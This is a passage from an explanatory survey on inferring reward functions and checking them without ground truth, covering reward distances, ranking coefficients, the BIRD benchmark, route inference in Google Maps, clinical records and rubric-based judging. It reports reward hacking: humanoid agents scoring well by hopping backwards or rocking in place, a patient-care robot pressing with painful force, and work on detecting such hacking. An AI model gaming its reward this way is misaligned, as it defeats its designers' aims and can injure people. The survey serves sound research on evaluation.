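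Fu and colleagues propose a method that infers one player's reward at a time while holding the other players to their observed strategies. This avoids computing equilibria, which can take a lot of computation. They prove that the observed behaviour is also at least approximately an equilibrium under the inferred rewards. A stronger guarantee that also covers the original rewards holds only if players cannot affect each other's situations, which is always true in one-step games but rarely in longer ones. As in the example, rewards inferred naively in this way led to undesirable behaviour when the agents met new players.

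They had more success with simulated auctions, where they could recover how much bidders valued what was for sale. An auction's rules already determine most of the reward, because the winner gains the item's value minus the price, and only the value is unknown. Network defence has no such rules, and attackers also respond to the defender, so installing a better defender can change the transition probabilities on which the inference relied.

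## How can a reward be checked when there is no correct answer?

Because evidence seldom singles out one reward, someone has to check the chosen reward before an agent acts on it. The check compares the reward with a standard, and it can be no more reliable than that standard.

| Check | Standard | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train an agent and watch it | The observer's opinion of the behaviour | Bad behaviour in the test environment | Errors that matter only elsewhere |
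| Measure the distance to a reference reward | The reference reward | Differences that would change behaviour | Errors in the reference |
| Predict an expert's choices | The expert's behaviour | Poor imitation | The expert's own mistakes |
| Compare rankings of runs | A person's ranking | Conflicts between the reward and that person | Faults in runs that nobody ranked |
| Apply pass-fail tests | The designer's thresholds | Runs that fall short of a stated requirement | Requirements that nobody wrote down |

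### Training an agent and watching it

Most researchers train an agent on the reward and watch what it does, which can reveal faults that are hard to see in the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of systems in which language models write rewards, describes a run with eight rewards for a robot that had to press a button. All eight passed the automatic checks on their code, but after training, the best agent pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst never did.

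Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and describe two ways it can mislead. A good reward can look bad because the learning algorithm failed, and a bad reward can look good because the agent happens to behave well during the check. For example, suppose a user likes place A best, then B, then C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and the observer is satisfied. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the place the user likes least.

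A learned reward can be bad even when the agent trained alongside it performs well. Gleave and colleagues found this using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in a simulated maze, where a moving point has to get around a wall. In both versions they tried, the agent that learned alongside the reward scored about −5 on the true reward, matching an agent trained on the true reward itself. New agents trained from scratch on the two learned rewards scored about −27 and −31, so testing only the original agents would have missed the problem with both rewards.

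A better learning algorithm does not necessarily make the check stricter. *A Bird's-Eye View* uses a modest one for its simple manipulation tasks, because a stronger one solves several of them under almost any reasonable reward, which hides the differences between rewards. Checking can also take a lot of computing. Each search for a humanoid robot's reward took roughly 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor. In driving or medicine, letting an untested agent act may be too dangerous.

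The observer also needs to recognise good behaviour. Anyone can see that a car has crashed, but if a cautious car and a bold one both complete the same trip, an observer can't tell just by watching which took the right amount of risk.

### Cancelling harmless differences

If a reference reward exists, researchers can compare a new reward with it directly, without training an agent. Subtracting one reward's values from the other's does not work, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues explain in *STARC* (2023). Multiplying a reward by a large positive constant changes its values greatly but leaves its ranking of policies the same. A reward with tiny values is also numerically very close to its own negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

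Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes potential-based shaping. It replaces each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S and S′ are states drawn at random, A is a random action and E is the average over these draws. A potential that makes state s look promising lowers the reward for leaving s by the same amount on every step, so subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels it. The other two averages cancel the potential of s′ and any constant.

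Suppose an agent moves between rooms A and B and earns 1 whenever it chooses B. A designer adds a hint with a potential of 10 for B and 0 for A, and γ is 0.9.

| Step | Original reward | Reward with hint | Both rewards after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the hint, steps from A earn 5 on average, steps from B earn −5, and the overall average is 0. The corrected reward for moving from A to B is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5, the same as without the hint.

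EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a sample of steps and converts it to a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The correlation does not depend on scale, so multiplying a reward by ten does not change the distance. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent loses little if it follows the best policy for a reward that is close to the true one:

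loss ≤ 16K × (typical size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

K is at least 1 and grows when the sample contains too few of the steps that good agents take. The guarantee extends to new environments if the sample covers what agents do there, but it is loose. If every reward is either −1 or 1, no loss can exceed 2/(1 − γ), so even when K is 1, the formula is informative only if the distance is below 1/8. In a grid of 100 cells with four actions, K can be as high as 40,000 if the sample is spread evenly over all conceivable steps. The distance would then have to be below about three in a million.

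In practice, the distance predicted performance much better than the formula suggests, provided the sample was broad enough. The table gives results from the maze, including a reward called Mirage that Gleave and colleagues designed to make their own method fail. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal.

| Reward | Distance on a random agent's steps | Distance on an expert's steps | Distance on a mixture | Score of an agent trained on it |
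|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.2 |
| Learned from exact scores | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | under 0.001 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks almost perfect on the expert's steps because the expert never goes near the false goal. A reward for network defence could have a similar fault if its only error concerned an attack that no recorded defender had faced.

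### Impossible steps and changing odds

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so many of the steps it evaluates are impossible, such as a household robot jumping across a room. A learned reward has no data on these steps and may give them arbitrary values. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem with a reward that was equivalent to the true one on every possible step and random on impossible ones. EPIC put it at a distance of 0.64 from the true reward, nearly as large as the distance for an unrelated reward, although agents trained on it did very well.

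Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws the next states from a model of the environment, so it evaluates rewards only on steps that are possible or nearly possible. It gave the same reward a distance of 0. In a robot-arm task, agents scored 82 when trained on a reward learned from exact scores and 33 when trained on one learned from comparisons. EPIC put the worse reward slightly closer to the truth than the better one (0.17 against 0.18), while DARD correctly put it farther away (0.064 against 0.050). But DARD assumes that the environment will stay much the same, and noise can distort it where neighbouring steps earn almost equal rewards.

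Neither distance cancels S′-redistribution, such as replacing expert A's scores of 10 and −50 with 0 and 40 at a 10% crash risk. Skalse and colleagues handle this with STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances. One version replaces the reward with

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

Here S′ is drawn from the environment's real transition probabilities, and V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, and the V terms remove shaping. Dividing the result by its size removes scale. The two rewards are then compared by taking an ordinary distance between their scaled results.

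The two driving rewards rank all policies identically at a 10% crash risk, so their STARC distance is zero, but at a 1% risk they rank some policies differently. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest using the probabilities of the environment where the agent will work. An engineer who doesn't know the future crash rate may prefer EPIC, which doesn't depend on those probabilities.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance between the learned and true rewards gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from switching to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly. The loss is measured under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. It is at most a constant times the distance, and for some pair of policies it is at least another constant times the distance. EPIC, another reward distance, gives neither guarantee in this form.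 On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD (a third reward distance) and 0.778 for EPIC.

The exact numbers are less dependable in larger tasks. In another robot-arm test, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a version that differed only by a harmless hint. The distance should have been 0 but was 0.90, compared with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite reward. The distances ranked the three rewards correctly, but somebody with only one reward to check would have found the 0.90 hard to interpret.

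In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object that estimating V can take about as much computation as training a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid. They also point out that data rarely cover enough steps for EPIC or DARD. On a 10 by 10 grid there are at least 10,000 conceivable steps, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance uses additional averages so that it still works with few recorded steps.

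### When there is no reference

All of this requires a reference reward, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that one is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing learned rewards with each other and grouping those that are close. They argue that a large group is more likely to be correct because several methods arrived at similar rewards.

That holds only if the methods could have made different mistakes. In the toll-road example, Bayesian IRL, maximum-entropy IRL and the economists' model give the same value for a minute because they use the same formula for choices. If some drivers had ignored the price, all three would be wrong by the same amount, and their agreement would be misleading. Nyanhongo and colleagues use distances for a more modest purpose, to recognise which agent an inferred reward came from. This doesn't require a correct reward, but it also doesn't show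 whether the agent's aims were good.

Even where a reference reward exists, matching it closely may not improve training much. *A Bird's-Eye View* reports EPIC distances of 0.2 to 0.45 between rewards written by language models and the benchmarks' own rewards, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for random rewards. Among the written rewards, distance had almost no correlation with the trained agent's score (−0.08 on tabletop tasks and 0.08 on simple movement tasks). One likely reason is that the benchmark's reward is not always the best guide for a particular learning algorithm. Another may be that the sample came only from competent agents, and the Mirage result shows how much can go undetected with such a sample.

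### Predicting what the expert does

Analysts who infer a reward from recordings can keep some recordings back and test whether the reward predicts them. The simplest score is action matching, the percentage of the expert's recorded actions that the learned policy also chooses. But Arora and Doshi note that two policies can differ in just one state and still have very different results. For example, a driver makes thousands of small decisions on a trip, and a policy that copies all of them except braking at one crossing would match well over 99%.

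Action matching can also give the wrong model a higher score. If drivers take the £2 toll road on 70% of trips, a policy that always takes it matches 70% of their choices. A policy that takes the road at random 70% of the time reproduces their behaviour exactly, but matches only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of their choices.

Arora and Doshi prefer to measure inverse learning error, the difference in value between the two policies:

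inverse learning error = ‖V(expert's policy) − V(learned policy)‖

Both values use the true reward, so a failure to brake is weighted by the damage it does. Two different policies have an error of zero if both are optimal. But calculating the error requires the true reward, so Arora and Doshi consider it useful only during a method's development, on test problems where the true reward is known.

Without an agreed reward, the error doesn't show which policy is better. Suppose the expert drives at a 10% crash risk and the learned policy parks. Driving is worth 4 and parking 0 under expert A's scores, so the error is 4 and the learned policy is worse. If we use expert B's scores instead, driving is worth −11 and parking is still worth 0, so the error rises to 11 even though the learned policy is now better.

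High action matching therefore shows that a policy imitates the expert well, even if the expert behaves badly. A policy could score as highly by matching Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver, who hit as many cars as possible, as by matching a careful one. Recordings also cover only the situations the expert reached. Skalse and colleagues raise this problem for test sets in general, because training an agent on a reward leads it into new situations, including some where the reward is mistakenly high.

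### Agreement with a person's ranking

Muslimani and colleagues use a person's ranking of runs, or of gambles over runs, as the standard and so avoid the need for a reference reward. They compare it with the order of the expected returns using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is a standard statistic called Kendall's tau-b:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

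For example, a crash scores −50 in expert A's reward, and a stakeholder would rather park than drive with a 10% risk of a crash.

| Pair | Reward prefers | Stakeholder prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe drive or parking | Safe drive | Safe drive |
| Safe drive or 10% risk | Safe drive | Safe drive |
| Safe drive or crash | Safe drive | Safe drive |
| Parking or 10% risk | 10% risk | Parking |
| Parking or crash | Parking | Parking |
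| 10% risk or crash | 10% risk | 10% risk |

Five pairs agree, one disagrees and there are no ties, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the crash score were −90, the risky drive would be worth the same as parking, so the disagreement would become a tie and σ would be 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91.

Any crash score below −90 gives a perfect 1, including −91, B's −200 and the −75,000 needed to hold the car to a sober teenager's standard. To tell these apart, the person would have to rank gambles with smaller crash risks. At a 1% risk, for example, driving has an expected score of 7.9 if a crash scores −200, but −10.1 if it scores −2,000.

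The coefficient also counts every pair equally, however serious the disagreement. The CARLA simulator's reward ranks a certain crash above staying parked, but it disagrees with the stakeholder on only two of the six pairs, so it scores (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33, which suggests mild agreement.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that rescaling a reward never changes its score, and that potential-based shaping doesn't either if the runs in each pair have the same starting conditions. They also tested how many runs a person needs to rank, using 54 rewards for the grid world where an agent must find food and water. Scores based on 12 varied runs had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200 runs. With 25 runs, the average correlation was 0.93.

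Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning then chose between pairs of rewards for the same grid world. Each saw an "expert's" ranking of 12 runs and made four choices under each of three conditions.

| Information given | Chose the better reward | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| Rewards and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
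| Rewards, coefficient and chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

The improvements in choice and workload were statistically significant, but the time savings were not. The times also leave out the work of producing the ranking. In 11 of the 12 reward pairs the study drew on, one reward was so bad that agents trained on it kept themselves fed for fewer than 2 of 200 steps. A test with more closely matched rewards might show a smaller benefit.

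Muslimani and colleagues generated the ranking from the task metric, the number of steps without hunger, and no domain expert took part. The study shows that the coefficient helps practitioners apply a standard that someone else supplied. A real expert's ranking could contain mistakes, which the researchers warn would make the coefficient misleading.

### Good enough instead of best

Yu, Wu and Ke (2025), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, replace the ranking with a set of tests. They observe that a driver wants to arrive safely, legally and within a reasonable time, rather than as fast as possible. In their method, pass-fail tests on whole runs define the goal, and separate numerical measures guide learning. On a standard set of simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way matched or outperformed agents trained on handcrafted rewards.

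Pass-fail tests are easy to discuss because a manager can say whether 40 minutes is too long for a trip without comparing it to anything else. But Yu and colleagues define success as passing every test on every run, so no risk of failure is acceptable. A car with even a one-in-a-million chance of crashing cannot be certain to pass "no crashes", and a parked car fails "arrive on time", so no policy qualifies. A designer could test a thousand trips together and allow some number of crashes, but choosing that number is the same judgement as choosing the crash score.

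### A benchmark for automated reward design

BIRD, the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design, makes it possible to compare several of these standards on the same agents. Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh published it in October 2026 in *A Bird's-Eye View*. The benchmark covers systems such as Eureka and the Reward Design Agent. The researchers rebuilt 14 published methods in one framework so that differences in computing budget or programming details would not distort the comparison.

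One study compared six methods that use a language model to write rewards, on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, without access to the ones supplied with the benchmarks. Each search trained 40 agents, eight in each of five rounds, except that one method used a smaller search. Five of the methods could use the benchmark's own signals during the search, while the sixth, the Reward Design Agent, relied on a model's assessment of video frames. REvolve did best overall, but no other method was consistently ahead of the rest.

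The researchers also tested 30 design choices separately, such as showing the language model the environment's code. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each agent that scored highest on its own reward during training
- giving the language model summarised feedback
- judging rewards by whether the agent completed the task
- letting the language model see the previous four turns of the conversation.

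A new method added five simple choices to the Reward Design Agent and outscored every published method except REvolve, although it was not given the benchmark's signals either.

These rankings all use the benchmark's scores as the standard. To check those scores, two of the researchers watched 257 clips without knowing which method had produced them. They rated how fully the robot completed the task and how natural its behaviour looked, meaning whether it did the task the way they expected.

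| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating of completion | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop manipulation | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple movement | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Care of a patient | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two weak correlations have different causes. In the patient-care tasks, the raters were probably too generous, because the camera often did not show whether the robot's tool had touched its target. In the humanoid tasks, the benchmark seems to be at fault, because it rewards upright forward movement that the raters did not consider walking. Nine humanoid agents earned more than 75% of the available reward, but the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that earned a similar reward by hopping backwards or rocking on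 the spot. A patient-care robot that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The raters agreed with each other more on completion (a correlation of 0.83) than on naturalness (0.54). Both figures are uncertain because both raters scored only 24 of the same clips for completion and 17 for naturalness. The two raters also worked on the paper and are not representative of the public, and the humanoid result covers only two tasks. But they gave the lowest naturalness score in 70 of 73 humanoid ratings, and were highly confident every time.

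The researchers also compared Claude Opus 5's ratings of the agents with the benchmark. For high-scoring agents, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark's by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. They conclude that the model is least reliable when it has to tell a good agent from a very good one. This may be right, but it depends on the benchmark being correct, and a judge should disagree with the benchmark when it gives a high score to a robot that hops backwards.

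### Finding an independent judgement

The standard used to check a reward may also need checking. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents software that looks for reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward but does poorly on the "true objective". Five specialists chose the true objectives over three rounds of discussion. Three experts then labelled 2,156 runs, and according to their labels, 78% of the runs the software flagged were reward hacking. The other 13,091 runs had no expert labels, so the researchers counted a run as reward hacking if at least three of their six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and do not use those runs to measure accuracy.

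Anyone who checks the five specialists could be checked in turn, with no natural end. But a check can be useful without a perfect standard if its mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the reward. If a designer and a reviewer each overlook 20% of serious faults, and their oversights are independent, 4% of those faults escape both. If the reviewer misses exactly the same faults as the designer, 20% still escape, and the review only increases confidence in the reward.

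By this measure, a language model that judges agents trained on its own rewards is a weak check. If it misinterprets "crawl", it may write the mistake into the reward and then approve the resulting behavior. In BIRD, Claude Opus 5 both wrote the rewards and judged the agents for the methods that could not use the benchmark's signals. The benchmark scores were a more independent check on those methods, although the public benchmarks may have been in the model's training data.

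Asking the same expert a different kind of question provides a partly independent check on the reward. In the study of pilots that Keeney describes, the pilots' choices between pairs of landings could reveal slips in their earlier answers. But a pilot who misunderstood the danger of low cloud would probably have made the same mistake both times.

A second expert is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes but may also want something different. If B objects to A's crash score, the cause may be a mistake or a difference in how much risk they accept. Asking both of them about consequences can help tell which. Collision statistics don't depend on either expert's opinion, and A can use them to compare the crash rate that would be acceptable under a score of −50 with that of real drivers. The statistics don't measure how bad a crash is, but the comparison replaces a number that is hard to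 judge with a situation that most people can judge with confidence.

When two judgements conflict, either could be wrong. The stakeholder with a coefficient of 0.67 could lower the crash score below −90 or decide that a 10% risk is acceptable. Neither the number nor the ranking automatically takes priority, though most people would probably give up the number once they saw what it implied. If A and B both went through this process, each could end up with a reward that fits their own considered preferences, and they might still disagree about whether the car should leave the garage.

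## How well inferred rewards have worked in practice

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually compare an inferred reward with what people already do. A close match is evidence of a good reward only to the extent that people's choices reflect what they want, and this varies widely between fields.

### Routes that drivers take

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), researchers at Google describe what they believe is the largest published study of IRL on a real task. They treated the world's roads as a decision process with about 200 million states, where each state is a stretch of road and each action is a turn onto another. Their data were recorded trips by people who used the app's navigation over two weeks. After removing trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths, they used 110 million for training and 10 million for testing.

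Maximum-entropy IRL is slow at this scale because every update must account for all the routes to a destination. A model that assumes drivers always take the best route is much faster, since a standard shortest-path algorithm can find that route, but it handles noisy data poorly. The researchers combined the two. In their model, a driver weighs all the options for the next H turns, as in maximum-entropy IRL, and then follows the best remaining route. Setting H to 1 gives Bayesian IRL, and removing the limit gives maximum-entropy IRL. The model was most accurate with H set to 10, and that version trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. The researchers suggest that real drivers may plan in a similar way, considering nearby options fully and only estimating the rest.

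They compared the inferred reward with a hand-written one that combined predicted travel time with manually tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. They scored each reward by the share of test trips on which the best route under that reward exactly matched the driver's.

| Reward | Driving, worldwide | Driving, nine test cities | Two-wheelers, test cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 38.9% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
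| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Inferred, weighted sum of features | not tested | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Inferred, most detailed version | 49.6% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The researchers report relative improvements of 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as mopeds. Worldwide, the share of matched trips rose from about 43% to 50%, so the best route under the inferred reward still differed from the driver's half the time. Many of those routes differed only in part, and the score on a measure that counts partial overlap rose from 0.69 to 0.72.

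In the test cities, inferring weights for a list of road features produced less than half of the gain for driving (2.8 of 7.6 percentage points). Most of the rest came from giving every stretch of road its own adjustment, which brings the reward to about 360 million parameters. One of these adjustments corrected an error in Nottingham, where the map data listed a road as private because it has a gate. The gate is never closed and people drive through it, so the algorithm raised the reward for that road without anyone having to know about the gate. But these adjustments do not carry over to new situations, such as a road that opens next year.

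The test shows that the inferred reward matches what drivers do more closely than the hand-written one does, but it can't show that the routes are better. If commuters keep to an old road because they have never heard of a faster one, a reward that favours the faster road scores as less accurate. The recorded drivers were also using a navigation app, so some presumably just followed its suggestion. The researchers acknowledge that their policy will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users really prefer.

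Even so, matching drivers' choices is a fairly good standard for judging routes, because the driver is the main person affected, has usually made similar trips before, and can ignore a suggestion at the next junction. A trial that offered drivers both routes and recorded which they took would be stronger evidence. The researchers did apply the policy in Google Maps, and said they would like to add personal preferences, walking and cycling.

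### Doctors' records

In intensive care, a bad recommendation can do harm before anyone notices. Liu, Ngiam and Feng (2019) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* that the rules for clinical decisions are usually unclear, that randomised trials are sometimes impractical, and that finding the best drug doses for sepsis by trial and error would be unethical. Researchers therefore prefer algorithms that can learn from stored records.

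The survey describes a general clinical reward that is positive if the patient's condition improves and negative if it worsens or stays the same. Taken literally, this penalises a doctor for keeping a failing patient stable, which may be the best anyone could do. The sepsis rewards described earlier avoid this by scoring survival, in some cases with a smaller term for organ failure. An analyst could instead infer the reward from doctors' recorded decisions. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (Major, Souza and colleagues, 2021) mentions a version of IRL that researchers have used on healthcare records to understand how expert doctors decide. This version estimates what would have happened under other treatments, because the records show only the treatment each patient received.

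| Reward | Who sets the trade-offs | What a good result on past records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Survival only | Designer | The policy would save more patients, if the estimate is right |
| Survival and organ failure | Designer | The policy does better on a mixture of survival and a stand-in for it |
| Inferred from records | Doctors who treated the patients | The policy resembles those doctors |

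An inferred reward could contain trade-offs that doctors make but would struggle to state, such as how much strain on the kidneys they accept for better blood pressure. It would also contain their habits, so if a hospital's protocol requires fluids for everyone with low blood pressure, the inferred reward will favour fluids whether or not they help.

All three rewards are hard to test on past records. To estimate how a new policy would have done, researchers look for patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends, and give those patients extra weight. In Gottesman and colleagues' study, doctors made about 13 decisions for each sepsis patient. If each decision independently had an 80% chance of matching the policy, about 550 of every 10,000 patients (0.8¹³) would be expected to have received the recommended treatment throughout. With a 50% chance, the expected number falls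 to about one.

A policy trained on a reward inferred from doctors' decisions will usually stay close to those decisions. More patients in the records will therefore have received the treatment it recommends, which makes the estimate of its performance more reliable. Staying close also leaves the policy less room to improve on the doctors, and the policies that might be much better are the hardest to evaluate from the records.

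Missing information causes further errors. Suppose doctors give a strong drug to the 30% of patients who look worse than their charts suggest, and these patients die more often. Because the charts don't record how patients looked, an agent trained on survival may learn to treat the drug as harmful. An analyst using a maximum-entropy method would see that doctors gave the drug to 30% of patients with similar charts, and would infer a mild preference for withholding it, although the doctors were sure of their choice in every case.

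Comparing a policy with the doctors under the reward the policy was trained on doesn't help much either. Doctors will look nearly optimal under a reward inferred from their choices, because the algorithm is designed to find a reward that explains those choices. Under a survival reward, an agent may appear to beat the doctors by recommending actions they rarely took, like the sepsis agent that favoured minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

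Researchers could also check whether fewer patients died when the doctors' doses were close to the recommended ones. However, an agent that recommended small doses for everyone would probably pass this test, because doctors give large doses mainly to the sickest patients. A clinical trial could show which policy saves more lives, but not how much organ damage a patient should accept for a better chance of survival.

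### Recognising an opponent's strategy

Imitation is the right standard for predicting an opponent, because a defender wants to know an attacker's aims without adopting them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification* (Rucker, Adams and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea with 36 simulated battles in a combat game. Two forces, red and blue, each had three teams of three or four computer-controlled players on an open field. Red always attacked directly, while the researchers steered blue towards a direct assault in 12 battles, an attack from the side in 13 and a retreat in 11. They recorded every player's position and health every three seconds.

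They inferred blue's reward with a version of Abbeel and Ng's method. Instead of counting features, it measures how similar two situations are, based on the distances to friends and enemies and the angles of fire. In each round, the reward for a situation is

R(s) = (similarity of s to blue's recorded situations) − (similarity of s to the situations of the policies found so far)

A situation therefore scores highly if blue was often in similar situations and the learned policies were not. The method produces a set of rewards, and Rucker and colleagues kept the one whose best policy came closest to blue's behaviour.

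They then trained a classifier to identify blue's strategy, testing it on each of the 36 battles after training it on the other 35. It was right 72% of the time using the inferred rewards and 61% using the similarity averages directly. Always guessing the most common strategy would be right 36% of the time. The difference between the two methods is about four battles, which could easily be luck.

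A second analysis grouped the rewards without using the strategy labels. Nine of the 11 retreats fell into one group and 20 of the 25 attacks into another. The remaining seven battles, which included all three strategies, all started with the forces very close together. Players in those battles died too quickly for any strategy to have much influence on their behaviour, so an analyst could not infer the strategy from it.

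In this study the researchers had chosen the strategies themselves, so they had an independent standard for checking the results. They could test whether rewards identify a strategy better than raw behaviour does, but not whether the inferred reward was blue's true aim. The test was also simpler than a real battle, in which opponents would react. While the algorithm learned, it controlled one blue player, and everyone else moved exactly as in the recording, whatever that player did.

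Major and colleagues propose something similar for real attackers, using data from the Tularosa study. In that study, professional red teamers, who attack networks to test their security, spent two days attacking copies of the same simulated network. Some copies contained decoys, and some participants were told that there might be deception, which made four groups. The experimenters recorded keystrokes, screens, network traffic and security alerts, gave the participants psychological tests, and asked about their beliefs.

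The decoys were simple, but they wasted attackers' time and made attacks on real machines less successful. Participants who believed in the deception were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt.

Major and colleagues describe how IRL could work on these data, using the same kind of behavioural model as maximum-entropy IRL, but they did not run it. They propose it because rewards in cybersecurity research often seem arbitrary and may not match how people attack. An inferred reward could guide a simulated attacker used to train defenders. They also suggest reversing its sign to get the defender's reward, assuming that the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

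Decoys violate this assumption. If attackers spent hours on a decoy that looks like a file server, IRL would infer that they value it highly. Reversing the sign of that reward would then penalise the defender whenever somebody attacked the decoy. An agent trained on the reversed reward might remove the decoys, even though the defender wants them to be attacked. The analyst therefore has to separate what attackers value from what they mistakenly believe. Major and colleagues recognise that a system that uses deception will probably need to represent the attacker's false picture of the network. The participants' reports of their beliefs could help with this.

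The study's design would also allow a fair test, in which an analyst infers a reward from the group that had no decoys or warnings and uses it to predict what the other groups did. Accurate predictions would show that the reward carries over to a changed network. But the reward would still describe the aims of professionals carrying out an exercise, which may differ from those of criminals or spies.

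### Judging work that has no right answer

Developers of language models face the same problem with essays, advice and research plans. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, cites research advice as a task without a uniquely verifiable solution, and calls for benchmarks that cover such tasks. Developers can train a reward model on people's comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did for robots. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) also describes having another language model make the comparisons. This is cheaper, but the reward then depends on that model's judgement.

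Developers can also ask experts for a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each:

reward = points for the criteria that the answer meets / total points

A rubric is a written reward for language, so it can have the same faults as the driving rewards. Suppose an expert's rubric for research proposals gives 5 points for a testable question, 3 for a suitable control group and 2 for a realistic budget. A proposal with only a testable question scores 0.5, the same as one with a control group and a budget but no testable question. The expert probably didn't intend to rate the two equally. A language model often decides whether an answer meets each criterion, which adds further errors.

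Rubrics are now common for tasks that are hard to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) cites *HealthBench* (2025), a test of language models on health, as a benchmark that relies on experts' judgement, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025), which uses rubrics for training. Its own experiments give some evidence that a rubric helps a model judge. When the language model Fable 5 predicted which of two research proposals experts preferred, it was right 46% of the time without the experts' rubric and 60% with it.

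Adding examples of the experts' judgements raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they often picked up simple rules from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. This is a familiar problem with learning from demonstrations, since a few examples are consistent with many different rules.

Published work can also demonstrate what experts value. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what the same communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, the models adopted the communities' topics and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that researchers went on to pursue.

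Like route matching, this score would count a brilliant idea that nobody had in 2026 against the model. *IdeaTaste* therefore adds an independent check, in which experts reviewed the models' proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. They rated the proposals below the papers, especially on expected success, and gave the lowest ratings to proposals with ideas that no human paper shared. So in this test, the models' departures from human practice were mostly worse ideas, which the match score alone could not have shown. But the experts were still predicting success, and could have undervalued ideas that were unfamiliar to them too.

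### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

*TASTE* tests whether language models can judge proposals for research on AI safety. Questions in this field are hard to settle by experiment, partly because many concern future systems. Baig and colleagues had a language model write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

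The experts' first judgements were almost useless as labels, since other experts agreed with them only 53% of the time. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for judgements the expert had expressed strong confidence in. Baig and colleagues consider the discussions and the confidence filter important for building a benchmark with high agreement. They also required the two scores to differ by at least 2 points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

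Recordings of the discussions show why experts disagreed.

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One expert misread the proposal | 17% |
| One expert did not know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
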